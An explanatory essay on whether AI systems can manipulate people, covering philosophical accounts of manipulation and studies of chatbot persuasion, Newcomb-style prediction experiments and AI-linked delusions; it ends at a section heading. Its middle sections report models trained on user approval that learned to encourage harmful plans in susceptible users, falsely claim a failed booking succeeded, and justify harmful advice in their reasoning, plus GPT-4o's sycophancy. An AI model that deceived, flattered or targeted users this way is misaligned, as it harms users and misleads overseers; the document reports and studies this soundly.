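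On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or attention to the wrong thing. Iago, for example, makes Othello jealous without cause. Ruth believes nothing false, so the question is whether the wording draws her attention away from something important. Philosophers disagree about whether to judge this by the speaker's own standard or an objective one. If the standard is the speaker's, the doctor is innocent, because he thinks that Ruth worries too much about side effects and that his wording corrects this. The chatbot may have no opinion about how much she should worry, and then we can't use this standard to judge it. If the standard is objective, the doctor, the pharmacy and the chatbot must all be guilty or all be innocent, since the same words have the same effect on Ruth.

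The pharmacy would be pressuring Ruth if it emailed her every evening, and so would the doctor if he made it clear that a refusal would annoy him. Nagging, guilt trips and emotional blackmail often work without deceiving anyone, which is why many philosophers say that manipulation is either trickery or pressure. Noggle suggests that both always work by causing a mistake, and that people who give in to pressure make the mistake of acting against their own better judgement. It isn't clear that pressure always works that way, since giving in to a nagging child may be sensible.

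### Hidden influence and indifference

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. This definition helps explain why prediction is useful to a manipulator. The pharmacy's forecast is private, so Ruth doesn't know that the pharmacy chose the wording to suit her. If the pharmacy told her that customers like her buy more when they see this figure, she could look for the other one. *Online Manipulation* (2019) opens with a more disturbing case, in which journalists reported that Facebook let advertisers reach vulnerable teenagers when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". The teenagers would not have known why an advertisement appeared just then.

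But manipulation isn't always hidden. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the method nor the aim. The account also doesn't distinguish the doctor from the pharmacy, because the doctor hasn't told Ruth why he chose his words either.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk accepts that manipulation can be open. On his account, a manipulator chooses a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the other person any reason to do what the manipulator wants. Klenk originally called this carelessness. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he now calls it indifference because "carelessness" suggested laziness, whereas manipulators often plan very carefully.

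Indifference does separate Ruth's advisers. Suppose a longer explanation, with both figures and a description of the headaches, would help her judge the pill better but make her less likely to take it. A doctor who would stick to "nine in ten" because it gets her to agree is manipulating her, however much he wants her to sleep, but one who would give her the longer explanation anyway is not. The pharmacy would also stick to "nine in ten", and so would the chatbot if its training rewarded approval alone, whether or not it gave people good reasons.

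This makes Klenk's account the most useful of these for machines, since it doesn't require bad intentions or even an opinion about the pill. But it may count too much as manipulation. It could include the man in the suit, who chose his clothes for their effect, although they tell the interviewer little about how he will work.

The doctor has to mention one of the figures first, but that doesn't excuse him. Noggle answers this kind of defence with a story about a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into one another. A man on his way to a job interview deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. He is still to blame for the push, even though some bumping was inevitable. The pill will do Ruth good, but that doesn't settle the matter either. On one common view, manipulation can be justified, as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing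 where a bomb is, but an honest method would still have been better if one had been available.

None of these accounts makes accurate prediction a condition of manipulation. A child can nag successfully without predicting how anyone will respond. Accurate prediction helps a manipulator find the method that works on a particular person, just as it helps an honest adviser find an explanation the person will understand.

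### Four features to look for in a machine

Philosophers developed most of these accounts for human manipulators, who have beliefs and aims. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask what it would mean for a system to manipulate people when its designers never intended it to. They propose looking for four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

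A system has an incentive to change people if changing them would increase its reward in training. A causal diagram can show whether this incentive exists. If one arrow runs from the chatbot's answer to Ruth's mood and another from her mood to the rating she gives, the chatbot can increase its reward by changing her mood. Training may or may not lead the system to act on this incentive, as the experiments with population-based training showed. Longer horizons also give a system more opportunities to change people. A video platform might make someone addicted over a thousand recommendations, though it can't with just one.

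Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers could ask people whether the system influenced them, but people may misunderstand the system, and the question may prompt them to say that it did.

On one definition, an action harms Ruth if she would have been better off without it, so judging harm means working out what would have happened otherwise. Her earlier state is the wrong baseline, because everything she learned from the chatbot would then count as a harmful change. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they want a system to affect them, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month. By that standard, software that changes a pupil's beliefs about mathematics is harmless if the pupil wanted to learn mathematics. But a platform that profits from people's time has little incentive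 to respect their answers.

### Why intent is hard to establish

Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this doesn't settle whether the system has a mind, and that it doesn't excuse the designers. A definition of manipulation that left out intent would be too broad. Early in training, a chatbot tries out answers partly at random, and an answer that happened to mislead Ruth would count as manipulation. But including intent means someone has to find out what the system was aiming at.

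Researchers have proposed formal tests of intent. Under one, roughly, an agent intended an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected the action to serve its goals at least as well as any alternative. Another also requires the agent to foresee that the action will cause the result and to be able to observe when the result occurs. Applying either test requires knowing what the system expects and values, which engineers cannot read directly from a language model.

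A system's behaviour may be easier to test than its goals. One proposal defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. Engineers could test the chatbot for this by telling it that a particular user finds "nine in ten" alarming and "one in ten" reassuring. If it switched to "one in ten", that would be evidence that it chooses words for their effect. If it switched only after they had retrained it on many such users, the selection probably happened during training, and the chatbot may just be repeating a phrase that used to get approval. Ruth would hear the same sentence either way, but only a chatbot that chooses words for their effect would adapt its methods to a new user without retraining.

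### Do personal data make a chatbot more persuasive?

If predicting a person's responses gave a machine power over them, a chatbot that knew more about someone should be much better at changing their mind. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this with 76,977 British adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), a study that involved the UK government's AI Security Institute. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular side, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the participants' final opinions with those of people who had not had such a conversation.

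Some of the models also received the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions nine further personal facts, such as age, gender and party. The final version of the paper, by Hackenburg and colleagues, gives the baselines needed to compare this personalization with other ways of making a chatbot more persuasive.

| Change to the chatbot | Shift in opinion without it | Extra shift |
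|---|---|---|
| Personal information about the participant | 8.5 points | 0.43 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 10.6 points | 1.59 points (projected) |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 points | 2.29 points |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, open models | 7.3 points | 2.32 points |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, commercial models | 9.8 points | 0.63 points |

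Personal information made the chatbots about 5 per cent more persuasive, and no method of using it added more than one percentage point. This fits with how poorly digital twins predict individuals. A model that can't predict how one person's opinions differ from those of similar people will be poor at selecting the argument that suits that person best.

Choosing replies by their predicted persuasiveness is a small-scale version of lines 1 and 2 of the argument about the all-predicting machine. A model trained on 56,283 conversations predicted how far each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the program sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which at least matched one version of the far larger GPT-4o. So forecasting people's responses does give a system some influence.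 But the method can only choose among the replies a chatbot drafts, and it added much less to commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were so similar.

The most persuasive replies were generally those with the most information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift in opinion of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions tested. Moral reframing, which recasts an issue in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Knowing which arguments work on most people therefore seems more useful for persuasion than knowing about the particular listener.

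When chatbots were told to persuade people with information, they made more factual claims, but a smaller share of them were accurate. Under those instructions, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 per cent of them were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The errors don't seem to explain the persuasion, because a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one that wasn't. But the average conversation lasted nine minutes, and nobody can check 25 claims in that time. If a chatbot's only instruction is to persuade, nothing in that instruction favours a true claim over a false one that works equally well. By Klenk's standard, such a chatbot is manipulating people, even if most of what it tells them is true.

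Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the best methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Those are large shifts for one conversation, and 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's original effect remained in a follow-up a month later. But the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to discuss politics. Outside a survey, many people would never start such a conversation, and most could end it whenever they wanted.

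### A study that seemed to disagree

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger effect of personal data. In the study, 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, either with another participant or with GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent knew the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2 per cent higher against GPT-4 with these facts than against a human without them (95 per cent confidence interval 26.0 to 160.7). The same facts did not detectably make human opponents more persuasive.

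Much of the apparent disagreement with Hackenburg and colleagues comes from the choice of comparison. The 81.2 per cent figure is based on comparing GPT-4 that had personal data with humans who had none, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human. The effect of the data alone is the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal data. The original paper reported that this difference was statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) identified a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that the data raised the odds by 48.7 per cent, with a confidence interval from −2.9 to 127.6. Each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates, too few to distinguish a tiny benefit from a very large one. Both studies' results can therefore be right, and the larger study gives the better estimate of what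 a few personal facts add.

The length limit may also have mattered. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it couldn't win by listing many facts. When a debater can make only one point, choosing one that suits the listener may matter more.

The kind of personal data probably matters too. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched the recipient's psychological profile. But *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no benefit from tailoring GPT-4's political messages to people's personal attributes. Hackenburg and Margetts, who ran that study, point out in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that finding no benefit with one model and one method doesn't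 show that personalisation can't work. A system with years of someone's private conversations would have far better material than these experiments provided.

Chatbots don't need personal data to be good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports in its title that AI is now more persuasive than human experts.

### Training that finds the susceptible few

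A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. If personal data moved 2 per cent of participants by 20 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average gain would be 0.4 points, about what Hackenburg and colleagues found. There is no evidence that this happened in their experiments, but *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed how training could produce a system that singles out such people.

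Researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained language model, to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one test, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, talked to the model as if to a therapist. Most of them gave better ratings to sensible advice, but a minority preferred encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage their plans while still giving everyone else good advice. It recognised them from hints in their background, such as a tendency to depend on the chatbot. Larger models from another family also learned harmful behaviour when trained on user approval.

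Such targeting requires only crude foresight, because the model had to predict which users would reward bad advice, not what each user would do next. Nobody had to intend this result, since training on approval favoured whatever got approval from each kind of user. On a service with ten million users, 2 per cent would be 200,000 people, and a tester who posed as a typical user would see nothing wrong.

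In another test, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave bad ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The first model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This may be worse in one respect, because users may never notice that they were manipulated, whereas they would eventually find out that they had no ticket.

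Mixing in ordinary safety training didn't help much either, even when it made up three quarters of the data, although it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. When the researchers asked the model to write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Anyone who read that reasoning to establish intent would have concluded that the model meant well. But the reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, since the training that changed its behaviour also changed how it explained itself.

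The users in these experiments were language models, so we can't infer from the results how many real people would reward bad advice. A milder form of the problem reached the public in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes work by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs during conversations about everyday advice.

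### Measuring manipulation in the laboratory

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments in which Google DeepMind tested one of its own models, Gemini 3 Pro, for manipulation. The 10,101 participants were in Britain, the United States and India. They discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a secret instruction to favour one side. One version of the instruction told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as arousing guilt or fear or creating a false sense of urgency. Another suggested no manipulative tactics and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that also favoured one side.

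The researchers measured actions as well as opinions. For example, participants could give up part of their payment for a trial of the supplement, and they learned only afterwards that the supplement did not exist.

In the policy discussions, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when it had instructions to use them, and 8.8 per cent did when it had only the secret goal. Both versions changed opinions about policy more often than the cards did, but the extra manipulation didn't make the model significantly more successful. The tactics did make some difference on other subjects, strengthening more people's existing views about investments and reversing more people's preferences about supplements. Results from India differed significantly from the British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons.

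This makes manipulation awkward to regulate. Akbulut and colleagues measure both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how often people change their minds, because the tactics may not work and some people may have been persuaded by a good argument. They regard an attempt to undermine someone's reasoning as harmful even if it fails.

### Where European law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act takes a narrower view. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if these distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate clause bans systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to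 age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Since 2 August 2025, companies that break it have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The law therefore gives the most weight to harm, out of the four features that Carroll and colleagues propose. Ruth risks at most a headache from her pill, so the ban would probably not cover the pharmacy or the chatbot, even if both manipulated her. The law is less demanding about intent. It covers techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so a regulator need not always show that anyone intended the distortion. But the word "purposefully" leaves room for dispute about a system that learned to manipulate by itself. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023),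 written while the law was still a draft, proposed that such a system could have the necessary intent without reasoning as a human does, if its manipulation formed a systematic pattern directed at some outcome.

On that reading, the ban could well cover a chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained, because it systematically encouraged drug use and violence in people who were likely to approve. But the clause on vulnerable people might not protect them, because it doesn't list gullibility as a vulnerability.

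## Why do machines seem to know what we will do?

Machines seem to know what people will do largely because people expect them to. A machine can give this impression without making any forecast. In recent experiments, people gave up money because an AI had supposedly predicted their choice, although no AI had made a prediction. Vague statements, flattery and selective memory can create the same impression.

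### Newcomb's problem for a dollar

A player faces two boxes. Box A holds one dollar, and Box B holds either three dollars or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only Box B. An AI has already predicted the choice. The organisers put three dollars in Box B if the AI predicted that the player would take only that box, and left it empty if the AI predicted that the player would take both. The player knows these rules but not the prediction, and nobody can now change what is in the boxes.

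| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

This is a one-dollar version of Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). In the original, one box holds $1,000, the other holds either $1 million or nothing, and the predictor is a being that has almost never been wrong. The one-dollar version comes from *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026).

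The case for taking both boxes is that Box B is already either full or empty, and the player gets a dollar more by taking both in either case. Taking both gives the player $4 instead of $3 if Box B is full, and $1 instead of nothing if it is empty.

The case for taking only Box B is that people who do so tend to find it full, if the AI is any good. Suppose it is right with probability p, whichever choice the player makes. The average winnings are then

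only Box B: 3p

both boxes: 1 + 3(1 − p) = 4 − 3p.

Taking only Box B pays more on average if the predictor is right more than two thirds of the time. If an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, people who take one box average $2.70 and people who take both average $1.30. With Newcomb's larger sums, the predictor needs to be right only slightly more than half the time.

The two sides disagree about whether a choice can be worth making because it is *evidence* of a good result, or only if it helps to cause one. Nozick defended taking both boxes with an analogy, which he repeated in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). A man doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills people in their thirties and gives them a taste for scholarship. The son would slightly prefer to be an academic, but he becomes a baseball player because that would be a sign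 that he doesn't have the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the son can't change who his father is, just as the player in Newcomb's problem can't change the prediction.

Defenders of taking one box reply that one-boxers end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, their opponents answer that the problem rewards irrational people. Some add that it would be sensible to turn oneself into a one-boxer before the prediction, even though leaving a dollar behind afterwards is still a mistake. *Two-boxing is irrational* objects that someone who has decided to take both boxes can justify it only as a way to get more than they would have got by taking one.

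The right choice may depend on how the predictor works. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues for taking both boxes if the predictor relies on statistical patterns, as any real one would today. He thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts in detail. The player then couldn't tell whether they were the real person or the simulation, and should take only one box because the simulation's choice determines what goes into it. In the *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 31 per cent of philosophers favoured one box and 39 per cent favoured both, although 73 per cent of decision theorists favoured both.

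Newcomb would have taken one box. Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, remembers him asking, "why fight a God-like being?" The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov wrote to Gardner that he would take both boxes. He expected to lose the million, but thought that was worth it as a vote for free will, "however futile".

### A prediction that nobody made

Naito and Shirado tested how 1,305 people respond to a predictor whose accuracy they know nothing about. In the first of four studies, 200 people played for real money. Half read that an AI had predicted their choice, and the other half that a random wheel had decided what went into Box B. In the AI group, 41 per cent took only Box B, compared with 26 per cent in the wheel group. The researchers had programmed the "AI" to predict that everyone would take only Box B, so for that group the box always held three dollars, and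 those who took it alone got a dollar less than if they had taken both boxes.

The second study, with 601 people, found a larger difference. Only 15 per cent took one box when a random generator filled it, against 45 per cent when they were merely told that an AI had predicted their choice and filled it. Some participants first chatted with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to make them feel "Understood" and "Predicted" and to end by saying that it knew what they would do. The chat made no detectable difference, with 42 per cent of this group taking one box.

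Combining the two studies gives an odds ratio of 3.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the first study, the odds of giving up the dollar were 41/59 with the AI and 26/74 with the wheel, a ratio of about 2. In the second study the ratio was about 4.3, so we can be more confident that the effect exists than of its size. A fair number of people gave up the dollar even when they thought the contents of Box B were random, so some of the choices in the AI groups probably reflect confusion or a taste for gambling.

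The effect also occurs when the predictor is human. In the third study, 303 people read three stories with the same structure as Newcomb's problem. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer them a job, based on a prediction of whether they will attend interviews elsewhere, and they must choose whether to turn down another company's interview. Across the stories, 10.6 per cent made the equivalent of the one-box choice when there was no prediction, 26.7 per cent when an AI had made one, and 36.6 per cent when a human expert had. Some participants rejected the AI's authority simply because they disliked the idea of a machine judging job applicants.

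### Why did they leave the dollar?

Naito and Shirado think the supposed prediction made people treat their own choice as evidence of what was in the box. In the second study, participants guessed that the AI would be right about 62 or 63 per cent of the time, although nobody had told them how accurate it was. This shows how readily people credit a machine with foresight. But their guesses were too low to justify taking one box, which is the better choice only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. At 62.5 per cent, one box is worth about $1.88 on average and both are worth about $2.13, even to someone who treats their own choice as evidence. People who took one box also didn't rate the AI as significantly more accurate than people who took both did.

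The researchers therefore add a second factor, which they call internal coherence, meaning how strongly people expect to follow through on what they anticipate doing. Someone who believes the AI has predicted their intention, but believes they can still change their mind, has no reason to leave the dollar. A statistical model that mixes the two kinds of reasoning fits the choices slightly better than one with evidential reasoning alone. But the researchers didn't measure coherence directly. They inferred it from the same choices it was supposed to explain.

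Some players' explanations suggest that taking one box can be an attempt to outwit the machine as well as a way of deferring to it. One wrote that the AI would expect a careful choice, "so I did the opposite." This player took only Box B to defy the prediction, but would have won nothing if the AI had predicted both boxes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz similarly found in the classroom that few of the students who favoured one box were reasoning from evidence.

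People may also act as if their choice affects the prediction, without really believing that it does. *Thinking through uncertainty* (Shafir and Tversky, 1992) calls this quasi-magical thinking. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, a computer program made the prediction from a database, and 65 per cent of the 40 participants took only one box.

In *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, 85 per cent of participants in one experiment made the one-box choice, but only 34 per cent did in the next, where the story added that the machine had collected information about contestants before the show and used it to make its predictions. Perhaps a machine seems less uncanny once people have some idea how it works. This is only a guess, because the second experiment also asked more comprehension questions and recruited people from a different website, and both experiments excluded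 over two thirds of their participants, mostly for failing such checks.

### A machine that seemed to improve

In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw after each one what the AI had predicted. It always predicted one box for half of them and both boxes for the other half. Although the predictions never changed, their overall accuracy rose from 50.7 per cent in the first round to 59.2 per cent in the last. Naito and Shirado interpret this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people adapted to the AI and so made it look more capable.

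A simpler explanation is that people learned which choice paid more. In the group where the AI always predicted both boxes, Box B was always empty, so taking it alone earned nothing and taking both earned a dollar. After a few rounds, a player could have reason to take both whatever they believed about AI. The rise in accuracy came from this group, in which the share taking only Box B fell to 30.6 per cent.

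If the predictions had drawn people towards the predicted choice, more players in the other group should have taken one box as the rounds went by, but the share stayed about the same. The learning explanation doesn't easily account for this either, since these players would have earned $4 instead of $3 by taking both boxes. Perhaps many were content with $3 and never tried the alternative. A player who took one box every time would have seen the AI be right every time, and would never have discovered that it would have been wrong if they had taken both.

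Learning therefore explains the rise in accuracy well, but it doesn't explain everything the players did. Naito and Shirado point out that 30.6 per cent is still twice the share who took one box with the random generator in the second study, and they conclude that the AI's influence survived repeated failures. However, the AI failed only when players took one box, and those who took both saw it succeed. Belief in its accuracy accordingly rose by about a point per round among players who took both boxes and fell by slightly more than a point among those who took one.

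A further experiment could separate the two explanations by telling some players that a fixed rule, unrelated to any prediction, fills Box B. If they abandoned an empty box just as quickly, the AI's authority would not explain their behavior. The forecast would still be self-fulfilling in a sense, but because of how the payments affected players' choices.

### Vague, flattering and memorable

People also credit a predictor with insight when its statements would fit almost anyone. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes a demonstration in which 39 psychology students took a personality test and, a week later, received identical written sketches, each with the student's own name on it. Most of the statements came from an astrology book sold at a newsstand. The students rated how well the sketch described them from 0 to 5, and the average was 4.26. They found out that the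 sketches were identical only afterward, when Forer read out the first statement, asked who had something similar, and every hand went up.

Psychologists now call this the Barnum effect, after the American showman P. T. Barnum. One of the statements was that the reader is sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved, which is true of nearly everyone and so doesn't distinguish one person from another. Digital twins have trouble predicting those differences between people. The students also trusted the test more than the evidence justified. The most sceptical of them accepted only 5 of the 13 statements and rated the sketch 2 out of 5, but still rated the test itself 4.

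Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, tried something similar with AI. They had 238 people answer questions about their birth and personality and play an investment game. Each person then received three predictions of their future investing, supposedly one each from astrology, a personality test and an AI. The researchers had written all three in advance, and they were nearly the same apart from their opening sentences. Half the participants read that they were rational investors who would do better than average, and the other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse.

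People rated the flattering AI predictions about 5 out of 7 for being convincing and accurate. They rated the astrological ones 0.66 points lower and those from the personality test about the same as the AI's. Flattery mattered more than the source, since unflattering predictions scored 1.19 points lower than flattering ones. There was no evidence that people with a more analytical style of thinking were less convinced.

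Those who believed the AI also tended to believe the astrology, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that faith in AI resembles superstition. That conclusion is a little hasty, because the predictions were nearly identical, and someone who really was a cautious investor had good reason to agree with all three. Stronger evidence comes from a separate questionnaire, which found that people with stronger paranormal beliefs were more convinced by the AI.

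Memory can make a forecaster seem more accurate than they were. In a 1993 study, the psychologists Scott Madey and Thomas Gilovich had people read a diary of a student's dreams and later experiences. The readers remembered more of the dreams that had come true than of those that hadn't. This bias appeared mainly when a prediction had no set date. For example, a dream about meeting an old friend is confirmed if they meet, but no particular day can prove it wrong.

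The same bias may help explain why so many people think their phones listen to them. Someone mentions a tent at dinner and sees an advertisement for tents the next morning. Suppose a person sees 100 advertisements a day, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of matching something they recently talked about. They will see a match about once every ten days by chance, and forget the other 999 advertisements. Companies also match advertisements to people much better than chance would, because they know what people search for, where they go and often who they were with. In 2018 Elleen Pan and colleagues examined more than 17,000 Android apps and found none that secretly recorded sound and sent it away, though some sent out recordings of the screen. Their automated tests can't rule out an app that listens only in special circumstances, but chance and the other data companies hold could explain the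 tent advertisement without one.

### Delusions about machines

For a few people, the belief that a machine knows or directs their life becomes part of a serious illness. As early as 1919, the Viennese psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling their thoughts, feelings and movements. One of them, a former philosophy student he called Natalija A., thought that a rejected suitor was operating an electrical machine in the shape of her own body. Tausk noticed that patients used familiar technology to explain how the machines worked. It is therefore not surprising that delusions now involve AI, and this alone doesn't show that AI causes them.

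Unlike Natalija's machine, a chatbot exists and can reply. In 2025 Joseph Pierre and other American psychiatrists reported the case of a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had been sleeping very little and taking a prescribed stimulant. In the chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief and assured her that she wasn't crazy. The same year, Hamilton Morrin and colleagues collected cases from news reports, including some in which users had come to regard a chatbot as godlike or thought it had revealed a special mission to them.

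Such reports establish that these delusions occur, and sometimes the order of events. They can also suggest a plausible mechanism, which is that a chatbot trained to please its users may agree with a false belief that a friend would question. But they can't show that a particular patient would have stayed well without the chatbot. Lack of sleep and stimulants can both contribute to psychosis, and someone who is already becoming ill may start talking to a chatbot all night.

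Case reports also can't show how common the problem is. Roughly 25 people in every 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. Among 100 million chatbot users, we would expect about 25,000 new cases a year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of those patients would have talked to one beforehand. Journalists pick out the most dramatic cases, while doctors miss others because they don't ask about chatbots. When Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients, they found a few dozen who seemed to have been harmed by using chatbots, often through worsening delusions. That figure depends on what doctors wrote down, so the true number could be considerably higher. Doctors who do ask can often read exactly what the chatbot told the patient, an advantage Tausk didn't have.

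## Does foreseeing an opponent's moves guarantee victory?

Foreseeing an opponent's moves does not guarantee victory. In tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player can only draw against a careful child, and in some games a player who can foresee the opponent's moves does worse because the opponent knows it. Strong players also win without knowing what their opponents will do, so a superhuman AI might defeat people without being close to omniscient.

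### A coin against a mind reader

In matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails and then reveal their choices. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose a machine plays Ann and wins if the choices match, so it has to guess what she will choose.

If Ann tosses a fair coin and plays whatever comes up, the machine can only break even. Let q be the probability that it guesses heads. Then

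chance of a match = q × ½ + (1 − q) × ½ = ½,

whatever the value of q. The machine may know everything about Ann's character, but her character no longer affects what she plays. The proof assumes that the machine can't predict the coin. If it could foresee the toss, it would win every round.

Tossing a coin protects Ann, but it also limits her to breaking even. If the machine always guessed heads, she could win every round by playing tails, but she would never find that out by tossing a coin. *What writing a failed rock paper scissors program taught me* (2025) makes the same point about its game, where random play is the best anyone can do against a perfect opponent but doesn't exploit a weak one's mistakes. The post also describes a contest with a separate bracket for programs that cheated. One of the winners made copies of itself, had each copy play a different move, and shut down the copies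 that lost. It didn't need to predict anything, because it had more control over the game than its opponents did.

Sherlock Holmes could have ended his regress with Moriarty in the same way, by tossing a coin to decide between Dover and the earlier station. Moriarty would then have had an even chance of catching him, however well he understood Holmes. Those odds are fair in a game for pennies, but little comfort to someone who plays once and dies if he loses. Randomising also helps only when both options are tolerable, so a borrower who wants to surprise her bank can't sensibly toss a coin to decide whether to repay her loan.

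### Machines that guessed

People who choose their own moves in matching pennies, instead of flipping a coin, fall into patterns. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, researchers at Bell Laboratories, each built a machine from telephone relays to exploit these patterns. Hagelbarger had a practical reason. He wrote in *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* that a telephone company has to serve large numbers of people whose needs keep changing, so a computer that could adjust to its surroundings might be valuable.

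*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) explains how both machines worked. Shannon's used three facts: whether the player had won the round before last, whether she had then repeated her choice or switched, and whether she had won the last round. For each of the eight possible combinations, the machine stored whether the player had next repeated or switched the last two times it came up. If she had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted that she would do it again. Otherwise it chose at random.

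Suppose Ann loses a round, switches from heads to tails, and wins. The last two times this happened, she stuck with the winning side, so the machine bets on tails. The machine's whole record of her habits is sixteen yes-or-no facts.

Hagelbarger's more elaborate machine kept a running count of whether repeating or switching would have won in each situation. How often it followed the count depended on its last two results in that situation. It always followed the count after two wins, followed it three times out of four after one win and one loss, and played at random after two losses.

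Shannon's machine could reportedly beat most people. It also beat Hagelbarger's machine by about 55 to 45 over several thousand games, with a third machine built by their colleagues acting as umpire. Breazu and colleagues recreated the machines in software and got almost the same result, an average of 55.8 to 44.2 over ten games of 100 rounds. But Shannon's machine needed time to learn. It was behind in three of the ten games after 50 rounds and ahead in all ten after 100.

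A small advantage also takes many rounds to show in the results. If each round is independent, a player who wins 55 per cent of rounds has an 84 per cent chance of being ahead after 101 rounds and a better than 99.9 per cent chance after 1,001. A bank with a million borrowers is in effect playing a very long game. An AI with one opportunity to seize power would be playing a single round, so it would need a much larger advantage to be as likely to succeed.

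According to LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, Shannon wrote that his machine was "aimed more nearly at Poe's method of play than von Neumann's." In a story by Edgar Allan Poe, a schoolboy wins all the marbles in his school at a similar game by judging how clever each opponent is. Von Neumann's method, from game theory, is to choose by flipping a coin. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game* (2019) describes a program that is closer to Poe's schoolboy and keeps updating a model of how its opponent makes decisions. Ann could use the same coin to stop all these machines from gaining an advantage.

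### When the predictor has to swerve

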